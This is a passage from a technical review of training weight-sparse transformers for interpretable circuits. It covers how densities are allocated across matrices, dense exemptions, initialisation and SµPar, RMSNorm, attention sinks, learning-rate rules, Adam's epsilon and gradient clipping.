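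In the same paper, RigL at about 95 percent sparsity reached a test accuracy of 88.3 percent with equal density and 90.8 percent with the kernel version of Erdős–Rényi. With the paper's own training method, the gap was only 0.4 percentage points. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found that the kernel version did better than equal density, in networks that learn to control simulated robots and similar systems. Such networks often take in a few measurements and output a few actions, so their first and last matrices can be much smaller than the rest. A large benefit in these networks is therefore weak evidence for a similar benefit in a transformer whose matrices come in only two sizes.

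The densities also depend on how the weights are grouped into matrices. Gao and colleagues mostly use attention heads with 16 channels. If a program treated each head's 2,048 by 16 query matrix as separate, the formula would give that matrix 64 times the density of the full query matrix. If the program stored query, key and value weights together, the combined matrix would get only 1.07 times the density of an MLP matrix.

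### Parts that stay dense

Many recipes exempt some parts of the network from sparsity. *Explore and Establish Synergistic Effects Between Weight Pruning and Coreset Selection* (2025) says that the version of RigL with equal densities leaves the first layer dense because that layer affects performance disproportionately. Another common rule for image classifiers also keeps at least 20 percent of the last layer. In ResNet-18, the first layer has only 9,408 weights, less than a thousandth of the network, so leaving it dense hardly affects the total. In the example transformer, 20 percent of the unembedding matrix would be about 839,000 weights, twice as many as the whole model is allowed to keep.

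When some parameters are exempt from sparsity, the reported figure can be much higher than the share of all parameters that are zero. In *SPDF*, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023) pretrained GPT models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using fixed random masks. They removed 50 or 75 percent of the weights in the four attention and two MLP matrices of every layer, but left the embeddings, biases and normalisation weights dense. At 75 percent sparsity, about half of all parameters were still nonzero in the smaller model and about 30 percent in the larger one (calculated from the published sizes). Pretraining the smaller model would take 60 percent of the arithmetic needed for its dense counterpart, and pretraining the larger one would take 40 percent.

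After pretraining, they trained all the weights on specific tasks. On one text-generation benchmark, the larger model scored 67.66 BLEU after pretraining at 75 percent sparsity, compared with 68.10 for the dense model. The gap is small partly because of the dense training at the end, so it doesn't show how well a permanently sparse model would do.

At a density of 1 in 1,000, the parts left dense can hold more nonzero weights than the rest of the model. The table shows the effect of leaving one part of the example model dense while the rest stays at 1 in 1,000, assuming the usual GPT-2 biases.

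| Part left dense | Extra nonzero numbers | Density of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10% |
| Biases | 0.15 million | 0.14% |
| Bigram table (added to the model) | 4.2 million | 1.1% |
| Embedding and unembedding | 8.4 million | 2.1% |
| First and last transformer layers | 100.6 million | 25% |

*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) says that the first and last layers are typically kept dense. The example model has a density of 2 percent if those "layers" are the embedding and unembedding, and 25 percent if they are the first and last transformer layers. A paper that reports a density should therefore list the parts it counts.

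Making the embeddings and biases sparse, as Gao and colleagues do, also makes the model easier to read. With 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, an average token writes to two channels of the residual stream. In the bracket-counting circuit, a reader can see directly in the weights that the opening bracket's embedding writes to three channels that act as bracket detectors. With a dense embedding, every token would write to all 2,048 channels, and a reader would have to work out which values matter. Dense biases would do less harm, because a bias adds a constant to one neuron or channel and doesn't connect it to another, but they would still increase the number of nonzero parameters by about 36 percent.

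The normalisation weights need no exemption. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream and multiplies each channel $i$ by a learned weight $g_i$. The next matrix multiplies the result by $W_{ij}$, so a program can replace $W_{ij}$ with $g_iW_{ij}$ and drop $g_i$. Every zero in $W$ remains zero, so the matrix gains no nonzero weights.

### The bigram table

The dense table of next-token scores described earlier is called a bigram table. If $B$ is this table, $h_t$ is the final residual vector at position $t$, after normalisation, and $U$ is the unembedding matrix, the scores for the next token are

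$$
\text{scores}_t=h_tU+B_{x_t,:},
$$

where $B_{x_t,:}$ is the row for the latest token $x_t$. Gao and colleagues found that the table improved the loss.

Counting the table raises the density from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90. The extra numbers are still easy to interpret because no other part of the model takes them as input, so they can't combine into longer computations.

The table affects how to interpret circuit sizes. In the quote-closing task, the two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening quote. If they end in the same token, the table adds the same scores to both and can't help tell them apart. Another task is to predict whether a colon should follow `else` or `elif`. If that word is the last token in the prompt, the table can supply most of the answer, so a small circuit would reveal little about the sparse weights. For such tasks, comparing circuits between models with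 and without a table could be misleading.

The approach also scales poorly to larger vocabularies, because the table grows with the square of the number of tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion entries, six times the total size of the example model.

### The missing comparison in sparse training

In the comparison of global and layer-wise ranking above, Jang and colleagues pruned a trained dense transformer, whose weights already had the scales set by dense training. They never restored removed weights, and they judged the results by prediction quality. They also tested a rule that changes the density steadily from one layer to the next. With the second-order score at 90 percent sparsity, this rule gave a perplexity of 45.28 on WikiText, slightly worse than the 44.49 for ranking within layers. On another dataset, C4, it did slightly better, at 40.78 compared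 with 41.23.

There is much less evidence on how to divide the weights in transformers trained to be sparse. Gao, Thangarasa, Wu and their colleagues all use equal densities in the parts they make sparse. Wu and colleagues' 500 training runs cover sparsities up to 93.75 percent, but none tests another allocation rule. These results show that equal density works, but not whether another division would work better. There is still no controlled comparison of allocation rules with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, for either loss or circuit size.

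The rule that gives the lowest loss might not give the smallest circuits. Moving connections from MLPs to attention leaves fewer edges to trace at each neuron but more at each attention channel, so circuits might grow for some tasks and shrink for others even if the loss stayed the same.

Since the matrices in the example model come in only two sizes, a first experiment could vary the ratio of attention density to MLP density while holding the total number of weights kept fixed. A ratio of 1 gives equal density, 1.6 gives Erdős–Rényi and 4 gives equal counts, while a ratio below 1 would make the MLP matrices denser than the attention matrices. A second experiment could let the division change during training. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021) describes a prune-and-regrow method called SNFS that moves connections between layers, whereas RigL fixes the number in each layer,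 which keeps the arithmetic per step constant. Until someone runs these experiments, equal density is the sensible default when 1 in 1,000 weights is kept, because Gao and colleagues used it for the models in which they found their published circuits.

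## Choosing initial weights and normalisation

Researchers usually choose the initial weights of a dense network so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. Removing connections upsets this balance, because each output then sums fewer inputs. One output of a sparse layer is

$$
y_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{in}}} z_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,x_i ,
$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the mask. Suppose the initial weights are independent of the mask, the inputs and each other, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The products of different terms then average to zero, so the variances of the surviving terms add up. At density $d$, about $n_{\text{in}}d$ terms survive, which gives

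$$
\operatorname{Var}(y_j)=n_{\text{in}}\,d\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].
$$

The output variance therefore falls in proportion to the density. To cancel this, the initial variance has to be $\sigma^2=1/(n_{\text{in}}d)$, where $n_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs (the fan-in) and $d$ is the density. The table shows this for a layer with 2,048 inputs whose average square is 1.

| Density | Connections per output | Output standard deviation if $\sigma^2=1/2048$ | Corrected $\sigma^2$ | Corrected $\sigma$ |
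|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 1 | 0.00049 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 2.05 | 0.032 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

At a density of 0.01, the signal shrinks tenfold at every matrix without a correction for density. Gradients shrink in the same way during the backward pass, but their scale depends on the number of outputs instead of the number of inputs. The first MLP matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, so no single weight variance exactly preserves the scale of both the signal and the gradients, but the density correction is the same for both.

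### Sparse maximal update parameterization

Correcting the initial weights fixes only the first step. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, 2024) also corrects the size of later updates. Its method, SµPar, extends maximal update parameterization (µP), a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with a model's width so that settings tuned on a small model also suit a large one. SµPar also scales them with density, the fraction of weights that are nonzero. It aims to hold constant the typical size of a layer's outputs, of the gradients it passes back, and of the change in its outputs after one optimizer step.

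The third requirement determines the learning rate. When AdamW changes the weights, the change in an output is

$$
\Delta y_j=\sum_i z_{ij}\,\Delta w_{ij}\,x_i .
$$

When the weights are random, the terms of the sum $\sum_i w_{ij} x_i$ partly cancel, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of connections. The terms that an update adds, $\Delta w_{ij} x_i$, tend to share a sign because the optimizer computes each $\Delta w_{ij}$ from the inputs $x_i$, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of connections. Adam also makes each update about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. With a hundredth of the connections, a step at the same learning rate therefore has a hundredth of the effect on the sum.

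Let $c$ be the number of connections per neuron divided by the number in the model used for tuning. The rules for the matrices inside the layers are then

$$
\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{base}}}{c},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\gamma_{\text{base}}}{c}.
$$

When density falls from 1 to 0.01 at the same width, SµPar multiplies the initial standard deviation by 10 and the learning rate by 100. Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate less steeply, in proportion to the square root of $1/L_0$. If a developer doubles the width and keeps the number of nonzero weights constant, each neuron has half as many connections, so SµPar would double both the initial variance and the learning rate.

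Dey and colleagues tuned the base settings on a dense model with 39 million parameters and a width of 256 by trying 350 random combinations. They then trained GPT-like models with fixed random masks on the attention and MLP matrices, leaving embeddings, biases and normalisation weights dense. In two-layer models of width 4,096, the best learning rate rose with sparsity under both the standard settings and µP, but stayed near $2^{-6}$ under SµPar. Using only SµPar's initial variance or only its learning rate did not keep the best settings constant.

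The largest models tested with SµPar had 610 million parameters, ten layers and a width of 2,048, and were trained on about 12 billion tokens. At 99.2 percent sparsity, which leaves 16 connections per 2,048 inputs, the loss with SµPar was 11.9 percent lower than with standard settings and 1.9 percent lower than with µP. Average accuracy on five language tests was above 40 percent with SµPar and 34 percent with standard settings. Random guessing gives 30 percent.

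The 1.9 percent is the better measure of what the density correction adds, since µP already includes the tuned base settings and the correction for width. Even with no weights removed, the standard model averaged 46 percent on the same tests, against 48 for µP. When Dey and colleagues picked the best learning rate separately for each method and sparsity in the two-layer models, SµPar's average lead was 0.8 percent over standard settings and 2.1 percent over µP. Much of the benefit is that a developer can tune one small dense model instead of retuning at every sparsity, which matters when a single large run takes more than nine days on an Nvidia A100.

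The rules are much less reliable when only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. The next table shows the values they give for a model of width 2,048, using the published base settings (an initial standard deviation of 0.0867 and a learning rate of 0.0162).

| Density | Initial standard deviation | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 2.0 |

In the last row, a single full-size Adam step would move a weight by twice its typical initial value. The derivation relies on averaging over many connections, but two connections leave little to average, and Dey and colleagues warn that training may behave differently when each neuron has few. The derivation also leaves out $\epsilon$. With the large $\epsilon$ that Gao and colleagues use, weights with small gradients move much as they would in plain gradient descent. The rule for plain gradient descent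 has the same density factor but a different width factor, so settings tuned at one width might not transfer to another.

### Annealed runs start dense

An annealed run starts fully dense, so its initial weights should be scaled for a dense model. If they were scaled for a target density of 1 in 1,000, every matrix would enlarge its signal about 32 times at the start. The surviving weights have to grow later to compensate for those removed.

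Less growth is needed than the formula suggests, because the projection keeps the largest weights rather than a random sample. The following figures are calculated for normally distributed weights.

| Density | Variance left by a random mask | Variance left by keeping the largest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 8.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

When only 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, the output's standard deviation falls to about 11 percent of its dense value under magnitude selection and 3 percent under a random mask. Restoring it would take multiplying the surviving weights by about 9 under magnitude selection and 32 under a random mask. Training changes the distribution of the weights long before the density gets that low, so the exact factors will differ.

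Dey and colleagues tested SµPar with gradual magnitude pruning on a cubic schedule and with RigL, which prunes and regrows weights. The best learning rate still rose with sparsity under standard settings and µP, but it fell under SµPar, so SµPar's correction was too strong. No one appears to have a rule that works for masks that change during training. For an annealed run, it is therefore sensible to start with an ordinary dense initialisation and then search over learning rates at the target density.

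### Gradient flow and the limits of a good mask

SµPar uses one variance for a whole matrix, but in a random mask the number of connections varies between neurons. With 2,048 inputs and a density of 0.01, most neurons have between 12 and 30. At 0.001, about 26 percent have exactly one and 13 percent have none (by calculation). Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, therefore set the variance separately for each neuron:

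$$
w_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{2}{\text{fan-in}_j}\right),
$$

where $\text{fan-in}_j$ counts the neuron's actual connections. The 2 compensates for an activation function that sets negative values to zero. They judge an initialisation partly by gradient flow, the sum of the squared gradients. A small gradient step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times this sum, so a value near zero means that training can barely start.

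They compared three initialisations on image classifiers with fixed random masks. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Sparsity | Dense variance | One corrected variance per layer | Corrected variance per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 95% | 63.0 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| LeNet5 | 98% | 11.4 | 56.5 | 90.0 |
| VGG16 | 80% | 51.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 70.6 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

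LeNet5 is a small network for recognising handwritten digits, and an accuracy of 11.4 percent is about what guessing would give. With the variance used for dense networks, gradient flow was so low that LeNet5 learned almost nothing for 1,000 steps and VGG16 for 5,000. Correcting the variance for each neuron's number of connections made little difference until 98 percent sparsity, where differences in those numbers no longer averaged out. At that sparsity, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 37 points with one variance per layer and 4 points with the correction per neuron.

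ResNet-50 is the closest of these networks to a transformer, because it has normalisation layers and skip connections that carry the signal past each block. The initialisation improved its gradient flow at first but had no effect on its final accuracy. A transformer that starts sparse may therefore tolerate a poor initialisation better than LeNet5 does, though ResNet-50 was 200 times as dense as the sparsest transformers.

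Evci and colleagues also tested whether a good mask is enough by itself. They trained a dense network, pruned it, and reused the resulting mask in two sets of runs. One set started from the dense network's own weights, saved at initialisation for LeNet5 and early in training for ResNet-50. This combination of mask and weights is called a lottery ticket. The other set started from new random weights. Both sets used the same connections throughout.

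| ResNet-50, 80% sparse | Accuracy | Distance from the pruned network's weights after training | Predictions that differ from the pruned network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 75.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Same mask, early dense weights | 75.7% | 39 | 9% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.2% | 216 | 20% |

The early weights helped because they already lay close to the pruned network's solution. They did not improve gradient flow, which was poor for lottery tickets too. The loss did not rise along a straight line from the lottery ticket's final weights to the pruned network's, but it did rise along the line from the randomly initialised network's final weights. So the lottery ticket had in effect relearned the pruned network, and the mask helped much less without initial weights that led to the same solution. This explanation fits earlier work, in which keeping only the signs of a lottery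 ticket's initial weights did little harm but shuffling the weights was harmful.

This suggests that copying the mask of a finished weight-sparse transformer and training from new random weights would probably give a worse model. A checkpoint therefore needs to include both the mask and the weights. Annealing also has an advantage over choosing a good mask in advance, because the mask and the weights develop together.

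### Why the models use RMSNorm

A transformer normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP block reads it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm. For a residual vector $h$, these are

$$
\text{LayerNorm}(h)_i=g_i\,\frac{h_i-\operatorname{mean}(h)}{\operatorname{std}(h)}+b_i,
\qquad
\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i=g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(h^2)}},
$$

where $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned. (Both also add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

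The first reason to choose RMSNorm is that it leaves zeros at zero. With $g_i=1$ and $b_i=0$, RMSNorm turns the channel values (3, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), while LayerNorm turns them into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). After LayerNorm, a neuron connected only to the second channel would receive a signal that depends on the first, even though no earlier part of the model had written anything to the second. Subtracting the mean in effect connects every channel to every other, which for 2,048 channels amounts to a dense matrix of 4.2 million entries. A circuit diagram that showed only nonzero weights would miss those connections. RMSNorm still lets channels affect one another, but only through a common scale.

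Zero serves as a reference point in the residual stream, but Gao and colleagues find that the stream's entries are rarely exactly zero. They therefore measure its sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest.

The second reason is that RMSNorm's weights fold into the next matrix without adding nonzero entries, as described earlier. LayerNorm's $g_i$ would too, but its mean subtraction and learned offsets $b_i$ would add many nonzero parameters. Folding in the mean subtraction means subtracting each column's average from all its entries. If a column has 2,048 entries and only two are nonzero, 1 and 0.5, its average is about 0.0007, so all 2,048 would become nonzero. The offsets would fold into the next layer's biases and give nearly every connected neuron a nonzero bias, far more than the budget allows.

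If $g_i$ stays separate during training, it can still influence the mask. The projection ranks $|w_{ij}|$, but the model uses $g_iw_{ij}$, so the projection may remove a small weight that has a large effect because its channel has a large $g_i$. Folding $g_i$ into the weights before training avoids this mismatch.

### What normalisation hides

RMSNorm gives the same output if the whole residual stream shrinks tenfold, so a developer who looks only at normalised activations won't notice the loss of signal. Sparsity can also leave little in the stream except the embedding. Suppose the embedding contributes a variance of 1 and, in a dense model, each of the 16 attention and MLP blocks adds 1. The embedding then makes up 6 percent of the final variance. If a random 1 percent of the weights inside the blocks are kept without correcting their size, each block's signal passes through two sparse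 matrices, so its amplitude falls a hundredfold and its variance ten-thousandfold. The 16 blocks together then add a variance of only 0.0016, and the embedding makes up 99.8 percent of the total. (These figures ignore the averaging in attention and the MLP's activation function.) The normalised stream still has the right size, but the model predicts from little more than the latest token.

Dey and colleagues found that the best initial weight size under µP jumped abruptly between sparsity levels. They attribute the jumps to the embeddings dominating the residual stream when the other layers are very sparse.

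Normalisation also doesn't correct the scale of signals inside a block. If queries and keys both shrink tenfold, attention scores shrink a hundredfold, and a head attends almost equally to every token. In the MLP, the GELU activation function is nearly linear for small inputs, so neurons with weak inputs become almost linear.

The backward pass has the opposite problem. RMSNorm divides by the size of the stream, so a stream ten times smaller passes back gradients ten times larger. A sudden loss of connections can therefore make the gradients jump even while the normalised activations look steady. A developer can catch these problems by logging the size of the stream before normalisation and the size of what each block adds to it.

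### Activation sparsity, attention sinks and small heads

Gao and colleagues use a function called AbsTopK to keep one activation in four. They apply it to the queries, keys and values, to the MLP neurons, and to what each block reads from and writes to the residual stream, but not to the stream itself.

If activations are normally distributed, keeping only the quarter with the largest absolute values preserves 72 percent of their total squared size. The bigger effect is on neurons with few connections. If each input is active for a quarter of tokens, independently of the others, a neuron with two inputs receives no signal for 56 percent of tokens, compared with 0.3 percent for a neuron with 20 inputs. Inactive inputs also give their weights no gradient, so sparse activations slow learning where connections are already scarce.

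Moderate activation sparsity helps, but sparse weights may reduce the need for it. Gao and colleagues found that activations became more concentrated as weights became sparser, and that weight-sparse models could keep more activations nonzero without mixing several concepts in one feature.

Some of their models also have attention sinks. In ordinary attention, a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it always copies something. A sink adds a learned number $s$ for each head to the denominator:

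$$
a_{ti}=\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i}}{e^{s}+\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j}} .
$$

When all the scores are far below $s$, the head copies almost nothing. The bracket-counting circuit described earlier uses the sink as a threshold. One of its heads copies almost nothing in a flat list and becomes active in a nested one, when the score rises above the sink. Without a sink, a head would need another way to do this, such as attending to a token with a value near zero, which could take more connections. In the ablation, sinks made attention circuits cleaner and had little effect on loss. They add only one number per head, or 1,024 in the example model.

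The usual 16-channel heads give 128 heads per layer at a width of 2,048. Small heads use the hardware less efficiently, but Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that each one seems more likely to handle a single concept. Sparse activations may explain why. A channel contributes to an attention score only if both its query and key values are nonzero. If each is nonzero a quarter of the time, independently, an average of one channel contributes to each score in a 16-channel head, compared with four in a 64-channel head. In the quote-closing circuit, the head that finds the opening quote uses a single query-key channel.

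Most of the models have no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text. Leaving them out had little effect on loss. In some earlier experiments, learned positional embeddings in separate read-only channels made the activations inside attention heads sparser and easier to interpret, so they may be worth keeping when interpretable attention matters most.

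## Setting the learning rate, warm-up, Adam and gradient clipping

Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates in every experiment and mostly left the other optimizer settings alone. To test those other settings, they changed one at a time and repeated the learning-rate search. The table lists each setting's usual value, the alternatives and the highest loss labelled on each plot.

| Setting | Usual value | Alternatives | Top of the loss axis |
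|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_1$ | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.95 | 1.35 |
| $\beta_2$ | 0.95 | 0.99, 0.999 | 1.35 |
| Weight decay $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.03, 0.3 | 1.4 |
| $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 1, 0.01, 0.001 | 1.55 |
| Gradient clipping | Root-mean-square of at most 1 | None | 1.5 |
| Warm-up | First 1% of training | None, 5%, 10% | 1.35 |
| Learning-rate decay | Yes | None | 1.9 |
| Extra factor of $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ | Yes | None | 1.35 |

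The paper describes the results for clipping, warm-up and the extra factor in words and shows the others only as plots. The last column is a crude guide to how much each setting matters, because each plot's axis has to fit the worst run at the worst learning rate. By that measure, leaving out learning-rate decay hurt the most. The tests used models 256, 512 and 1,024 channels wide, compared with 2,048 in most of the main experiments. They also measured prediction loss rather than circuit size, so the settings that produce the smallest circuits could differ.

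Gao and colleagues' AdamW settings are ordinary apart from $\epsilon$. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the same $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and weight decay, but with an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ and a peak learning rate of 0.001. The only learning rate labelled on Gao and colleagues' plots is 0.1, a hundred times higher. The difference is probably partly due to how they define their schedule.

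### Raising the learning rate as the density falls

Gao and colleagues found that models with fewer nonzero weights need higher learning rates. They therefore take an ordinary schedule $s_t$, which rises during warm-up and then decays, and multiply it by one over the square root of L0:

$$
\gamma_t=\gamma_0\,s_t\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{L_{0,t}}}=\frac{\gamma_0\,s_t}{\sqrt{d_t}} .
$$

Here $d_t$ is the density at step $t$, and the total number of weights $N$ only sets the scale, so that the extra factor starts at 1. The values in the next table are all calculated, for a density that falls linearly to 0.001 over the first half of training. For the last column, $s_t$ is also assumed to reach 1 at the end of warm-up and then fall linearly to zero.

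| Share of the annealing period | Density | Extra factor | Learning rate relative to $\gamma_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (end of warm-up) | 98% | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10.1% | 3.15 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 1.1% | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 31.6 | 16 |

The learning rate barely changes for most of the annealing period, rises sharply at the end and then declines, which Gao and colleagues call a sharkfin shape. The axis in their plot ends at 0.5, which fits a linear decay with the extra factor scaled to end at 1 instead of starting there. If the ablation plots use the same scaling, a labelled rate of 0.1 would mean about 0.003 after warm-up and 0.05 at the peak for a target density of 1 in 1,000, so the dense early phase would train at a fairly normal rate.

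Annealing gave no benefit without the extra factor. This may be because an ordinary schedule peaks when the model is almost fully dense, and has fallen to half its peak when the model reaches its target density. Any $\gamma_0$ would then be too high for the dense phase or too low for the sparse one.

The rule has a drawback when the anneal is linear, because the learning rate more than triples in the last hundredth of the annealing period, while the projection removes ten of every eleven remaining weights. With a cubic anneal, the factor would already be 22 at the 90 percent mark, and most of the increase would be over before the end. Extending a linear anneal to 80 percent of training, as Gao and colleagues do for their largest and sparsest models, lowers the peak from 16 to 6.4 times $\gamma_0$, because the ordinary schedule has decayed further by then. Anyone who changes the annealing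 period should therefore retune the learning rate.

Gao and colleagues present the square-root rule as an observation. Several explanations are plausible, though none comes with a direct test:

- Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so an update to $L_0$ active weights has a total length of about $\gamma\sqrt{L_0}$. Dividing the rate by $\sqrt{L_0}$ keeps that length constant.
- The surviving weights may have to grow. If a matrix keeps the same sum of squares with a thousandth of the weights, a typical weight is 32 times as large, and a step has to be 32 times as large to change it by the same percentage.
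- Larger surviving weights raise the threshold that a masked weight has to exceed in a single step. With a fixed learning rate, the mask would gradually freeze.

The first explanation is the weakest for these models, because it assumes that all weights move about equally far, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 prevents that. Square-root scaling also raises the learning rate much less than the theoretical rule for fixed masks described earlier, which would raise it 1,000-fold.

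### What an epsilon of 0.1 does

As in the earlier example of two masked weights, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 hardly affects a weight with a steady gradient of 10, but it cuts the step of a weight with a gradient of 0.001 to about $0.01\,\gamma$. For weights with gradients far below 0.1, the AdamW update becomes

$$
\theta_t\approx\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}\left(\hat m_t+\epsilon\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right).
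$$

This is plain gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of $\gamma/\epsilon$, or $10\,\gamma$, with an ordinary penalty on squared weights of strength $\epsilon\lambda=0.01$. Holding a weight at 1 against this penalty takes an average loss gradient of magnitude 0.01. With the default $\epsilon$, a far smaller gradient would be enough if its sign were consistent. The large $\epsilon$ therefore makes it harder for a weight that does little to reduce the loss to stay large and remain in the mask.

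The size of Adam's $\epsilon$ also affects which masked weights can return. With a tiny $\epsilon$, a masked weight with a negligible but steady gradient takes a full step and may displace a useful weight. There are 999 masked weights for every active one, so even rare cases would add up. This may be why a large $\epsilon$ suits sparse training, but Gao and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.1. The smallest alternative they tested, 0.001, is still 100,000 times the default, so their ablation doesn't show how well the default would work.

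Work on dense language models mostly favours a tiny $\epsilon$. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports similar perplexity for every value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-6}$. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lowering $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ allowed larger updates early in training, and the size of the gradient settled sooner and at a lower level. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes runs in which the gradients became so small that $\epsilon$ dominated Adam's denominator and learning stopped. However, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) found that $10^{-30}$ was too small for a model with 26.8 billion parameters.

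*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that a larger $\epsilon$ did help when fine-tuning dense language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Training often diverged suddenly, and raising $\epsilon$ made this less common. The paper suggests that a tiny $\epsilon$ makes Adam's steps nearly constant in size, even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. The larger value slowed learning, but a higher learning rate could compensate. Gao and colleagues also combine a large $\epsilon$ with a high learning rate.

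The effect of setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 depends on the size of the gradients. When $\epsilon$ is negligible, multiplying the loss by a constant leaves Adam's steps unchanged, but when $\epsilon$ is 0.1, dividing the loss by 1,000 has the same effect as raising $\epsilon$ to 100. A program that averages the loss over tokens can therefore behave quite differently from one that sums it, even with identical settings.

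Gradients also change with the size of the model. *Don't be lazy* (2025) recommends scaling Adam's $\epsilon$ with the raw gradients, which in its setup means making it inversely proportional to the width. If that rule held here, a value of 0.1 tuned at a width of 256 would become 0.0125 at 2,048. The rule comes from dense models, and it may change if the model gets wider while the number of nonzero weights stays the same.

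A developer can measure directly how much $\epsilon$ matters in a run. *Watch Your Step* (2026) compares Adam's update with and without it. In PyTorch's form of Adam, the measure is

$$
e_\epsilon=\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}-\dfrac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}\right\|}{\left\|\dfrac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}\right\|}.
$$

A value near 0 means Adam is equalising step sizes as usual, and a value near 1 means $\epsilon$ dominates. In a sparse model, computing it separately for active and masked weights is worthwhile because the masked weights would otherwise outweigh the active ones.

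### Warm-up

Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 1 percent of training in most experiments. They found this warm-up critical for stability at higher learning rates, and it substantially improved the best loss they could reach. A longer warm-up was slightly better still. In a dense-model test in *M+Adam* (2026), doubling the warm-up from 1,000 to 2,000 steps also lowered the loss slightly, from 3.2364 to 3.2321.

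Warm-up stabilizes training while the model is still mostly dense. If density is annealed linearly over the first half of training, it is 98 percent when a 1 percent warm-up ends and 80 percent when a 10 percent warm-up ends. The riskier period comes halfway through training, when the learning rate peaks and the last large cuts happen. Warm-up helps then only indirectly, by keeping the first steps stable at a higher $\gamma_0$, which also allows a higher learning rate later.

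### Gradient clipping

Gao and colleagues call gradient clipping essential for stability. In *M+Adam*'s test on a dense model, though, the loss was almost the same with clipping (3.2364) as without it (3.2356).

The large $\epsilon$ may explain part of this contrast, because it removes much of Adam's normal protection against outlier gradients. Suppose a weight has had a steady gradient of 0.001, and one unusual batch gives it a gradient of 1. With the default $\epsilon$, the unusual batch also increases $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so the step shrinks from $\gamma$ to about $0.45\,\gamma$. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the step grows from $0.01\,\gamma$ to $0.31\,\gamma$, more than 30 times its usual size.

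An outlier can also slow later learning, because its square stays in the second moment after its effect on the first moment has faded. If the unusual gradient were 100, the weight's steps would fall below half their normal size after about 57 steps and stay there for about 150 more. If clipping cut it to 1, they would never fall below about 78 percent of normal. (These figures are all calculated with Gao and colleagues' values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.)

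Gao and colleagues limit the root-mean-square of the gradient, which is its length divided by the square root of the number of entries. Dense training code usually limits the length itself, often to 1, so their limit is looser than it looks. For the example model with 411 million weights, a root-mean-square of 1 corresponds to a length of about 20,000, if the program computes it over the whole model. Clipping at that level could matter only if the gradients were far larger than usual, either because training became unstable or because of how the program scales the loss. Anyone copying the settings can check this by logging the root-mean-square of the gradient before clipping. If it never comes near 1, clipping has no effect, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is probably too large as well.

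### How Adam causes loss spikes

A loss spike is a sharp rise in the loss that later subsides. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces many spikes to Adam's second moment $v_t$. The experiments used dense models, but the mechanism depends only on the optimizer and the curvature of the loss.

Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate is too high for the curvature. In a valley with curvature $h$, each step goes past the bottom by more than it started from if $\gamma>2/h$. Adam divides the learning rate by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon$, so its condition for stability is approximately

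$$
\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}\right)H_t\right)<\frac{2}{\gamma},
$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the steepest direction. The factor with $\beta_1$ accounts for momentum.

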